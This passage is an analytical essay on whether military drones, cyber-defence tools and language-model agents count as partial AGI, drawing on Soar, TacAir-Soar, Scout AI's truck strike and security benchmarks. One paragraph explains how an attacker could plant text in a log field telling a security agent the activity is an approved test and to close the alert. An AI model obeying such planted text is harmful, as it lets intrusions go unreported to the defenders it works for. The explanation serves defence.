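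In Theron's paper, he and Kott were more hopeful about the research. They suggested that the necessary techniques were not entirely out of reach and that a robust agent might take about ten years. But in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (2018, revised 2019), Kott, Théron and colleagues still knew of no agent with all the required abilities. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), Kott described most security tools as watchers that could block a connection or quarantine a file but did little to plan a response in several steps or repair the damage afterwards.

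Language models have since made part of Kott's judgement outdated. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes an agent in which a language model reads system logs, estimates the attacker's tactics, proposes several responses and predicts their results. If new alerts don't match the prediction, the model revises its estimate. A single model performs much of the sensing and planning in NATO's design.

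*BlueSTAR* (2026) reports tests of another defender that uses a language model, against seven attack sequences based on real intrusions. The defender worked on two test networks without modification, a clear advance on the classifiers that failed when researchers moved them to new data. But when the researchers gave language models the raw security data directly, even the best one processed it 3.7 times too slowly, and only 3.8% of its detections were correct. The language model needs other software to prepare the data, so a narrow tool can be a useful part of a broader defender, but the ability to reason about an unfamiliar attack still comes from the language model. The tests also took place on prepared networks, so they don't show whether such a defender could run on a small battlefield computer with no outside connection.

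### What turns parts into a general system

Parts have to share knowledge before they can work as one mind. Suppose engineers install an intrusion detector on a drone, and the detector flags strange commands arriving at the flight computer. A human pilot who heard about the alert might start to doubt the map, the target list and the latest orders. The drone would keep using each of these as before unless an engineer had connected the alarm to it.

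Connecting parts this way becomes laborious as their number grows. Linking each of n parts directly to every other part takes n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for ten parts. A shared memory needs only ten connections. But it helps only if each part can use what the others store there, and the vehicle detector has no input for a warning about false commands.

A general system also needs flexible goals. Planners can set the Swedish drone to prioritize trucks over engineering vehicles by changing two numbers, but they can't set it to find a safe river crossing for ambulances, because that would require using the same parts on a new task. Engineers could add a program for finding crossings, but that would be a second narrow system next to the first.

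Soar, a program begun in 1982, was an early attempt to meet these requirements. In *SOAR*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) set out to build the basis for a system that could perform the full range of mental tasks. Soar treats every task as a search through a "problem space" of possible situations and the operators that change one into another. In the eight puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three board, the situations are arrangements of tiles and each operator moves one tile into the gap.

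Soar stores its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. When the rules can't determine what to do next, Soar reaches an "impasse" and sets a subgoal of resolving it. If it can't choose between two moves, for example, it may try both in its working memory and compare the results. It then saves the outcome as a new rule, a process called chunking, so that it can skip the search next time. Chunking works on every task Soar performs, and rules learned from one eight-puzzle problem could help with another.

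By 1987 Soar had solved many small puzzles, parsed some simple language and done about a quarter of the work of R1, a commercial program that configured computers. Laird and colleagues wrote that Soar had the capabilities of a general intelligence "only in part". They listed the major gaps, including deliberate planning, interaction with the outside world and the ability to take on new tasks automatically. People still had to supply much of the knowledge for each task.

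The word "partial" means more for Soar than for a drone, because Soar used the same memory, goals and learning method on unrelated tasks, and its designers could say what was missing. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia lacks one component of general intelligence but can still hold a conversation, do sums and cook a meal. The drone has only one or two components and very little to connect them to.

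The component argument shows that drones and detectors perform functions that some general systems would also need, but it can't show that they are slightly general, because a part need not have the properties of the whole. For example, a surgeon's optic nerve helps her operate but contains none of her knowledge of surgery.

### TacAir-Soar and the forerunner argument

According to the forerunner argument, military machines count as partial AGI because work on autonomy could eventually produce AGI. War gives governments a reason to pay for machines that can cope with danger, deception and lost communications, and methods developed for those problems might be useful far more widely.

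TacAir-Soar, a simulated combat pilot that researchers began developing in 1992, is a good test of this argument because it used an architecture meant for general intelligence to do a military job. DARPA was planning a training exercise with about 50,000 simulated soldiers, vehicles and aircraft, but could afford only about 1,000 human participants. Existing software could perform simple manoeuvres but needed constant direction from people who had trained for about six months, so DARPA wanted programs that could do the job without that direction.

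The pilot program broke its mission into smaller and smaller goals. To defend an airfield, it might fly a patrol until an enemy aircraft appeared on radar, then set the goal of intercepting it. That goal could lead to another, such as getting into missile range, and then to firing. A simplified rule might be "If the enemy is in range and the orders allow an attack, propose firing a missile." New information could change the plan at any point.

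TacAir-Soar did all this without having to recognise anything in a picture. The simulator gave it the altitude as a number instead of an image of the altimeter, and listed radar contacts in a similar form. TacAir-Soar therefore lacked visual recognition, the Swedish drone's main component, but was much better at pursuing and changing goals.

In a large exercise in 1994, TacAir-Soar shot down human pilots in simulators more than once, but it also lost aircraft to missile batteries its developers hadn't known were there. Its biggest success came in the 1997 Synthetic Theater of War exercise (STOW-97), where it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 continuous hours (Jones, Laird and colleagues, *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, 1999). It could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions, coordinate with people and accept new orders in flight. It could do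 a wider range of work than the Swedish drone can, though all within military aviation.

TacAir-Soar's developers wrote nearly all of its knowledge of flying and fighting by hand, with help from military pilots, and by the end of the 1990s it had more than 5,000 rules. Soar handled the choice between operators and the management of goals, but the developers seem to have left chunking, its learning mechanism, out of the deployed pilot. They also built a separate system, RWA-Soar, for helicopters. A general architecture can therefore run a narrow system, much as a laptop can run a program that only plays chess.

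The order of events fits poorly with the forerunner argument. Soar existed for about ten years before TacAir-Soar, and Laird and colleagues trace Soar's origins to the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems. The simulated pilot grew out of this earlier research on general intelligence, though building it may well have taught researchers how to improve Soar.

DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research helped fund Soar in the 1980s. Their support is good evidence that military money can advance research on general intelligence, but it doesn't show that weapons advance it.

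### Where today's general-purpose models came from

Today's general-purpose models developed mainly from research on language. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind most of these models, and tested it mostly on machine translation. Developers then trained larger and larger transformers to predict text. Combat drones and intrusion detectors do not seem to be direct forerunners of these models.

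The military funded several steps in the history of language models. The Office of Naval Research supported work on the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. DARPA later paid for research on translation and for the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, which eventually supplied much of the text that the models learned from. Language models and military AI also share some methods. For example, developers use reinforcement learning to train both chatbots and simulated fighter pilots. This makes the two related, but it doesn't make either a forerunner of the other.

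Ideas now often move from general AI into cyber defence. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025), for example, takes a design for AI agents that is not specific to any field and applies it to defending networks.

Even if chatbots had developed directly from combat drones, that would not show that the drones were partly general. The Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards, was a forerunner of the computer, but it could only weave. ENIAC, which the US Army commissioned to calculate artillery tables, was a forerunner of modern computers and already a general-purpose computer. Its first major job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. ENIAC was general because people could set it up to do many kinds of calculations, and that would have been true even if nobody had ever built another computer.

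Research on military autonomy might still lead to AGI, even if it has not done so directly so far. Engineers might discover, perhaps, a way for machines to learn safely from a few deceptive examples, which Kott thought the battlefield would demand. But a 10% chance that this research leads to AGI would not make the Swedish drone 10% AGI. The drone's abilities were fixed when it took off, and a later discovery would not change what it could do over that test range.

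## Weapons and security tools built on general-purpose AI models

The Swedish drone and Kitsune are fairly easy cases because neither contains anything that can do more than one kind of task. Some newer weapons and security tools contain a general-purpose model, which is a large model that can do many unrelated tasks and is usually trained on text, images and code. The model that plans an attack might also be able to translate a letter or explain a tax form. If the model is partly general, a weapon built around it might be too.

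### Scout AI's strike on a truck

In February 2026 Scout AI, a Californian startup, released a video of a ground vehicle and several drones carrying out a strike that a commander had ordered in ordinary language. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes how the system worked, drawing on an earlier report in Wired. A model with more than 100 billion parameters turned the order into a plan and passed parts of it to models of around 10 billion parameters running on the vehicle and the drones. These smaller models sent commands to the software that drives and flies the machines. The vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, and one of them flew into an unarmed truck and exploded.

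The larger model has roughly 30,000 times as many parameters as the Swedish drone's object detector. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up 200 gigabytes, compared with the detector's 6.4 megabytes.

According to Scout AI (2026), its planning software, Fury Orchestrator, reads each machine's documentation, including the commands the machine accepts, and then writes instructions in that format. Suppose a drone accepts the commands "fly to", "circle" and "send video". If a commander asks Fury to find a red vehicle, it might write a "fly to" command with the coordinates of a road junction, followed by a "circle" command with a radius of 100 metres. The drone's existing autopilot keeps it in the air. In the demonstration, one aircraft identified the truck, and Fury redirected the other machines to support that aircraft and then assessed the damage.

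The Swedish drone's engineers had divided its mission into steps before take-off. Fury apparently did this itself, which would give it a higher grade for goal complexity on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

Accounts of the human role differ. Scout AI said in February that the commander had to approve Fury's plan before the mission began and that a human stayed "in the loop" to supervise. Jacobs reports that the strike took place without real-time human intervention. In its April announcement of $100 million in new funding, Scout AI (2026) described the mission as "fully autonomous, end-to-end". All three descriptions could be true if a person approved the plan and then only watched. That person would have approved a plan to find and attack a truck, but would not have looked at the truck and then approved the strike.

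No outside body seems to have tested the system. Scout AI says it used real hardware without a script or manual control, but does not say how many attempts it made or how often the software chose the wrong vehicle. It also claims Fury can work with poor communications, but does not say whether anyone jammed the signals that day. According to Jacobs, the company expected the system to need at least another year of development before deployment. OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock's Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war*, a brief about a visit to the training site, describes all-terrain vehicles roaming hillside trails at a military base to train the company's models.

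New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* reports the company's claim that Fury can read the technical documentation of an unfamiliar machine and work out how to control it. Engineers usually have to write the code that connects a system to a new machine by hand. This claim matters more for generality than the strike does because, if it is true, Fury can adapt to equipment that its developers did not prepare it for, though it would use the equipment for the same kind of mission. The magazine's writer was not entirely convinced, and wondered whether such drones might invent plans that had nothing to do with reality and insist on carrying them out.

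A successful mission doesn't show whether a machine contains a general-purpose model. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a demonstration at Fort Knox in October. One of four robotic vehicles climbed a hill, spotted a possible target and stopped. Two others moved up to support it before a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. A human operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone. The vehicles came from a DARPA programme on driving across rough ground, and nothing in the account suggests that they used a language model, so engineers can apparently get coordinated hunting from narrower software.

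### How a language-model agent investigates an alert

Security companies have been quicker than armies to use general-purpose models. When an anomaly detector raises an alarm, a language-model agent can try to find out what happened.

The agent works in a loop. The model receives the alert and a list of tools, such as a program that searches sign-in records. It writes a request to one of the tools, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request or, if it has enough evidence, a report. Lazer and colleagues call this monitoring "more active", because the agent can keep track of earlier events and extend its search to other users, computers and programs.

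Suppose that an accountant's account signs in from a new country at 2 a.m. This invented example shows what an agent might do.

| Step | Request or conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the account's sign-in records | Correct password, new device |
| 2 | Propose two explanations | The accountant is travelling, or someone stole the password |
| 3 | Search the staff calendar | The accountant is in the office all week |
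| 4 | Check for recent changes to the mailbox | A new rule forwards every invoice to an outside address |
| 5 | Search for other sign-ins from the same internet address | Two more accounts |
| 6 | Write a report | Probable theft of three passwords, with advice to disable the accounts |

The anomaly detector's work ends before step 1. It might give the same score to a thief and to an accountant on holiday, since both produce an unusual sign-in. The agent can separate the two because the model can use a calendar entry as evidence about whether a password was stolen, without anyone writing a rule that connects them. Human analysts do this kind of follow-up after an alarm, and it requires several abilities that Kitsune lacks, including reading text and weighing rival explanations.

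The same flexibility gives attackers a new method of attack. Many log entries contain text that an outsider can choose, such as a username or a browser name. An attacker could use such a field to write that the activity is an approved test and that the agent should close the alert. A language model might follow this instruction because it receives both its instructions and the evidence as text. Kitsune doesn't have this weakness because its inputs are 115 numbers.

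Errors can also build up over a long investigation. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and no later step corrects a mistake, the chance of an error-free investigation is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. Agents can sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so the real figures may be higher, but small improvements in a model can make a large difference to a long task.

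### Tests of agents on defensive work

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) built *ExCyTIn-Bench*, one of the closest tests of this kind of investigation. They ran eight simulated attacks on a Microsoft cloud network and collected the logs in 57 tables. An agent had to write its own database queries to answer questions about the attacks, such as which account an intruder had used, and could earn partial credit for finding some of the steps that led to an answer. The best model scored 36.8%, and the average was 24.9%. A few months later, Microsoft reported that GPT-5 had reached 56.2%. Newer models would probably do better still. The rise is informative because it came mostly from better general-purpose models, which nobody had to teach about that particular network.

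How much help an agent gets from other software also matters. An agent that starts from a short list of alarms has a much easier job than the language models that had to process raw security data in the BlueSTAR tests.

Agents have done better at a different part of defence, finding and repairing flaws in programs. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams entered automatic systems that combined language models with conventional bug-hunting programs. The systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. Some of this success is due to the conventional programs, so the results don't measure the language models alone.

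Agents may also be useful as assistants. In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported an experiment with 148 security analysts. Those helped by an AI agent finished their investigations 45 to 61% faster and were 22 to 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI, whose agent they used, sponsored the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

None of these tests measures generality, because all the tasks are in computer security. An agent might investigate alerts very well but be unable to do anything else.

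### The breadth of current models and the argument over AGI

The best general-purpose models can do a much wider range of tasks than any of these tests covers. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on 43 research-level mathematics problems. When the first version of that problem set came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

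Astra also did fairly well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. People can solve all the games, but the best model in March had scored about 0.5%.

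*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Some credible people call such models AGI. The prominent AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the chatbots of the time already qualified, despite many flaws, because they could handle a wide range of subjects and tasks. In 2026 four academics at the University of California, San Diego (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) made a similar case in *Nature*. They pointed out that people count as generally intelligent without being perfect or knowing everything, and thought it unfair to demand more of a machine.

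Others disagree. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, even after the model's results on the foundation's own test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, disputed the label, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts using a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Among the experts who expected AGI this century, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050.

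Much of this dispute is about how high to set the standard. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasise breadth, while the institute's definition requires excellent performance in each of a very large number of jobs. Someone could accept all the test results and still take either position. Both sides can agree that current models are far broader than a vehicle detector, and "partial AGI" is a fairly natural description of a model that one side calls general and the other considers not general enough.

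### Whether a weapon inherits the model's breadth

A weapon that contains a general-purpose model is not necessarily partly general itself. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, mentions a person who connected ChatGPT to a gun that responded to voice commands, after which OpenAI cut off his access. If the model could still write poems, the combined system had a broad range of abilities, but the gun added only one of them and the rest came from the chatbot.

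A professional developer would probably change the model before putting it into a weapon. Jacobs reports that Scout AI retrains general models to plan missions and interpret camera images instead of holding ordinary conversations. Training on a new task can weaken a model's other abilities, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can also restrict which tools a model uses and what kinds of output it produces.

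These changes can have very different effects. Suppose testers give a model 100 unrelated tasks, from summarising a letter to planning a bus route, and repeat the test as developers turn the model into a weapon controller. The figures in this example are invented.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 80 |
| After retraining on military missions | 60 |
| After developers also restrict its output to eight vehicle commands | 2 |

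Retraining caused some of the loss of breadth, but the restriction on output caused most of it. The model may still be able to summarise a letter, but the weapon cannot output the summary. If the developers let the model write freely again, it would complete 60 tasks without further training. Removing restrictions from the Swedish drone would not restore any comparable abilities, because no part of it can summarise a letter.

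The software around a model can also make it more capable. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with different software, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage the information the model was working with. Because such a score measures the whole system, it makes little sense to assign a general-purpose model's score to every product that contains the model.

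A better test is to give the finished system tasks outside its mission. Testers could give it new instructions in the usual way, but they couldn't retrain it, add tools or change its code. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the tasks after the system was finished, so that the developer couldn't prepare for them. The tasks should also be possible with the system's existing equipment, because it would be unfair to fail a drone for lacking the hardware a task requires.

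No one seems to have published such a test of a weapon. The last column below contains guesses based on how the systems work.

| System | Task outside its mission | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish drone | Find a safe river crossing for ambulances | Fails |
| Kitsune | Find forged invoices | Fails |
| Language-model security agent that can write freely | Find contradictory deadlines in a contract | Probably succeeds |
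| The same agent, limited to "close alert" and "call analyst" | Find contradictory deadlines in a contract | Fails |
| Scout AI's vehicle and drones | Survey storm damage to a village and report in Spanish | Unknown |

The security agent might refuse to read the contract only because its instructions limit it to security work. If it can do the task after someone deletes that instruction, it had the ability all along.

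If Scout AI's machines did well on several tasks like the storm survey, that would be decent evidence that the whole system had some general intelligence, and better evidence than another hundred successful strikes on trucks. Learning to control an unfamiliar machine from its manual would also be evidence, but weaker, because the system would still be doing the job its developers intended.

The result may also depend on the drone's radio link. Small computers on drones can't run the largest models, so a drone might rely on a model in a data centre. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in early 2026, it planned to keep its models in the cloud and off "edge devices" such as drones, partly to prevent their use in fully autonomous weapons. Its rival Anthropic rejected the idea that this separation creates a clear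 boundary. A model in a data centre can do much of the planning that leads to a strike, even if a small detector on the drone makes the last decision.

Both companies have a point that matters for classifying the drone. While the link works, the drone may be part of a system that can answer questions, read maps and make new plans. If an enemy jams the link, the drone can use only what its own computer can run. In the Swedish design, that would be an object detector and some formulas. Scout AI's drones would keep a 10-billion-parameter model, which could preserve more of the full system's abilities, but probably not all of them.

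Developers can also use a general-purpose model to build a narrow tool. Lazer and colleagues describe Argos, in which a language model writes readable rules for finding anomalies in measurements taken over time. An organisation that runs only the rules has a detector about as narrow as Suricata. The detector doesn't include the general system that wrote its rules, just as Suricata doesn't include the human experts who wrote its rules.

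### Whether general-purpose models are reliable enough for weapons

A public dispute over the use of general-purpose models in weapons began in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted access to its models. In response, Pete Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, ordered officials to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. But Transformer quotes him as saying that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons."

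Amodei's statement deserves some weight because Anthropic knows its own models well and was turning down business. But it includes neither an error rate nor a threshold for how low that rate would have to be. It is also about fully autonomous weapons, so it doesn't rule out models that help a human commander.

Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy pilot, goes further. She wants to ban generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) from controlling or guiding any weapon, even under human supervision, until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate. A model hallucinates when it makes something up, such as a court case that never happened.

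Her argument uses four levels of reasoning. A drone needs skill, the first level, to stay balanced in the air, and rules, the second, to keep to its area and take the right pictures. Conventional software handles both well. The third level, knowledge, is the ability to make a new plan when no rule fits. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and communication delays kept its operators from stepping in. The fourth level, expertise, is judgement when many important facts are unknown. In 1991 American forces bombed an Iraqi plant that had a sign in English saying it made baby milk, and people still disagree about whether it was a legitimate target.

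Cummings argues that companies want language models to supply the third and fourth levels, where hallucinations do the most harm. She also doubts that human supervision would solve the problem, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure may become overloaded and accept whatever the machine recommends.

Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites studies in which GPT-4, released in 2023, made successful plans in about 12% of attempts and found correct routes in 10.3%. She also reports that OpenAI's newer models hallucinated at rates of 33 to 79%. Those rates came from factual questions, many about obscure matters, that OpenAI used to expose such errors. They don't measure how often a model would mistake a bus for a tank.

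She is also wrong to say that neural networks always give different outputs for the same input. The Swedish drone's detector should draw the same boxes for the same picture every time. Language models' outputs vary mainly because developers have the models choose words partly at random, which they can turn off. But a model that makes the same mistake every time is still unsafe, so this correction barely weakens her conclusion.

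Her strongest argument is the need to predict errors, which better test scores don't remove. A commander can keep a sensor that fails in fog out of fog, but it is much harder to work around a model that fails one time in a thousand for no apparent reason. Showing that failures are that rare also takes a lot of testing. After 300 perfect missions, the error rate could still be about 1%. An army would need around 3,000 perfect missions to be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.1%, and Scout AI has published one. A major update to the model could also mean starting the tests again.

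Cummings acknowledges that the ban on battlefield use she supports would make some failures slower to find, and that simulation alone may never make a weapon reliable. Developers of driverless cars discovered some failures, such as sudden braking for objects that weren't there, only on real roads. She proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and physical test ranges where weapons could meet unusual situations without endangering the public.

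Supporters of military adoption mostly argue that going without AI is risky. Jacobs reports that Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, told Wired that the United States needs to use AI in defence to remain competitive. Horowitz also said that it is hard to verify that these models are reliable, so he and Cummings disagree less about the technology than about how to respond to it.

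Soldiers' safety is another reason. US European Command asked for the Fort Knox demonstration to explore sending vehicles ahead of troops to find the enemy. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports an argument by two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, that drones and long-range weapons have made large formations easy to find and attack. They want autonomous machines to go first and look for enemy positions, obstacles and safe routes. In a two-week Army simulation, 13 soldiers operated a mix of robotic and crewed machines and did not feel more strained as the missions became more complex. Military Times notes that this was a simulation of one particular team, not a brigade in combat.

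These are good arguments for autonomous machines, but most of them don't depend on a general-purpose model. The vehicles at Fort Knox could scout ahead while a person decided whether to attack. A general-purpose model would be most useful if one commander had to direct many different machines in plain language, or if something happened that nobody had planned for. However, its reliability is hardest to establish in unfamiliar situations.

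Even if Amodei and Cummings are right, unreliability doesn't show that these models lack general intelligence. People are generally intelligent, yet they misread maps and shoot at their own side. A model could be broad enough to count as partial AGI and still make too many mistakes to control a weapon. The navy's automatic guns, by contrast, are reliable enough to fire without approval but can do only one thing.

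The demand for reliability may push developers towards narrower weapons, which are easier to test. They could limit a general-purpose model to a few commands, one type of mission and a short list of targets, but each limit would remove some tasks the weapon could otherwise do.
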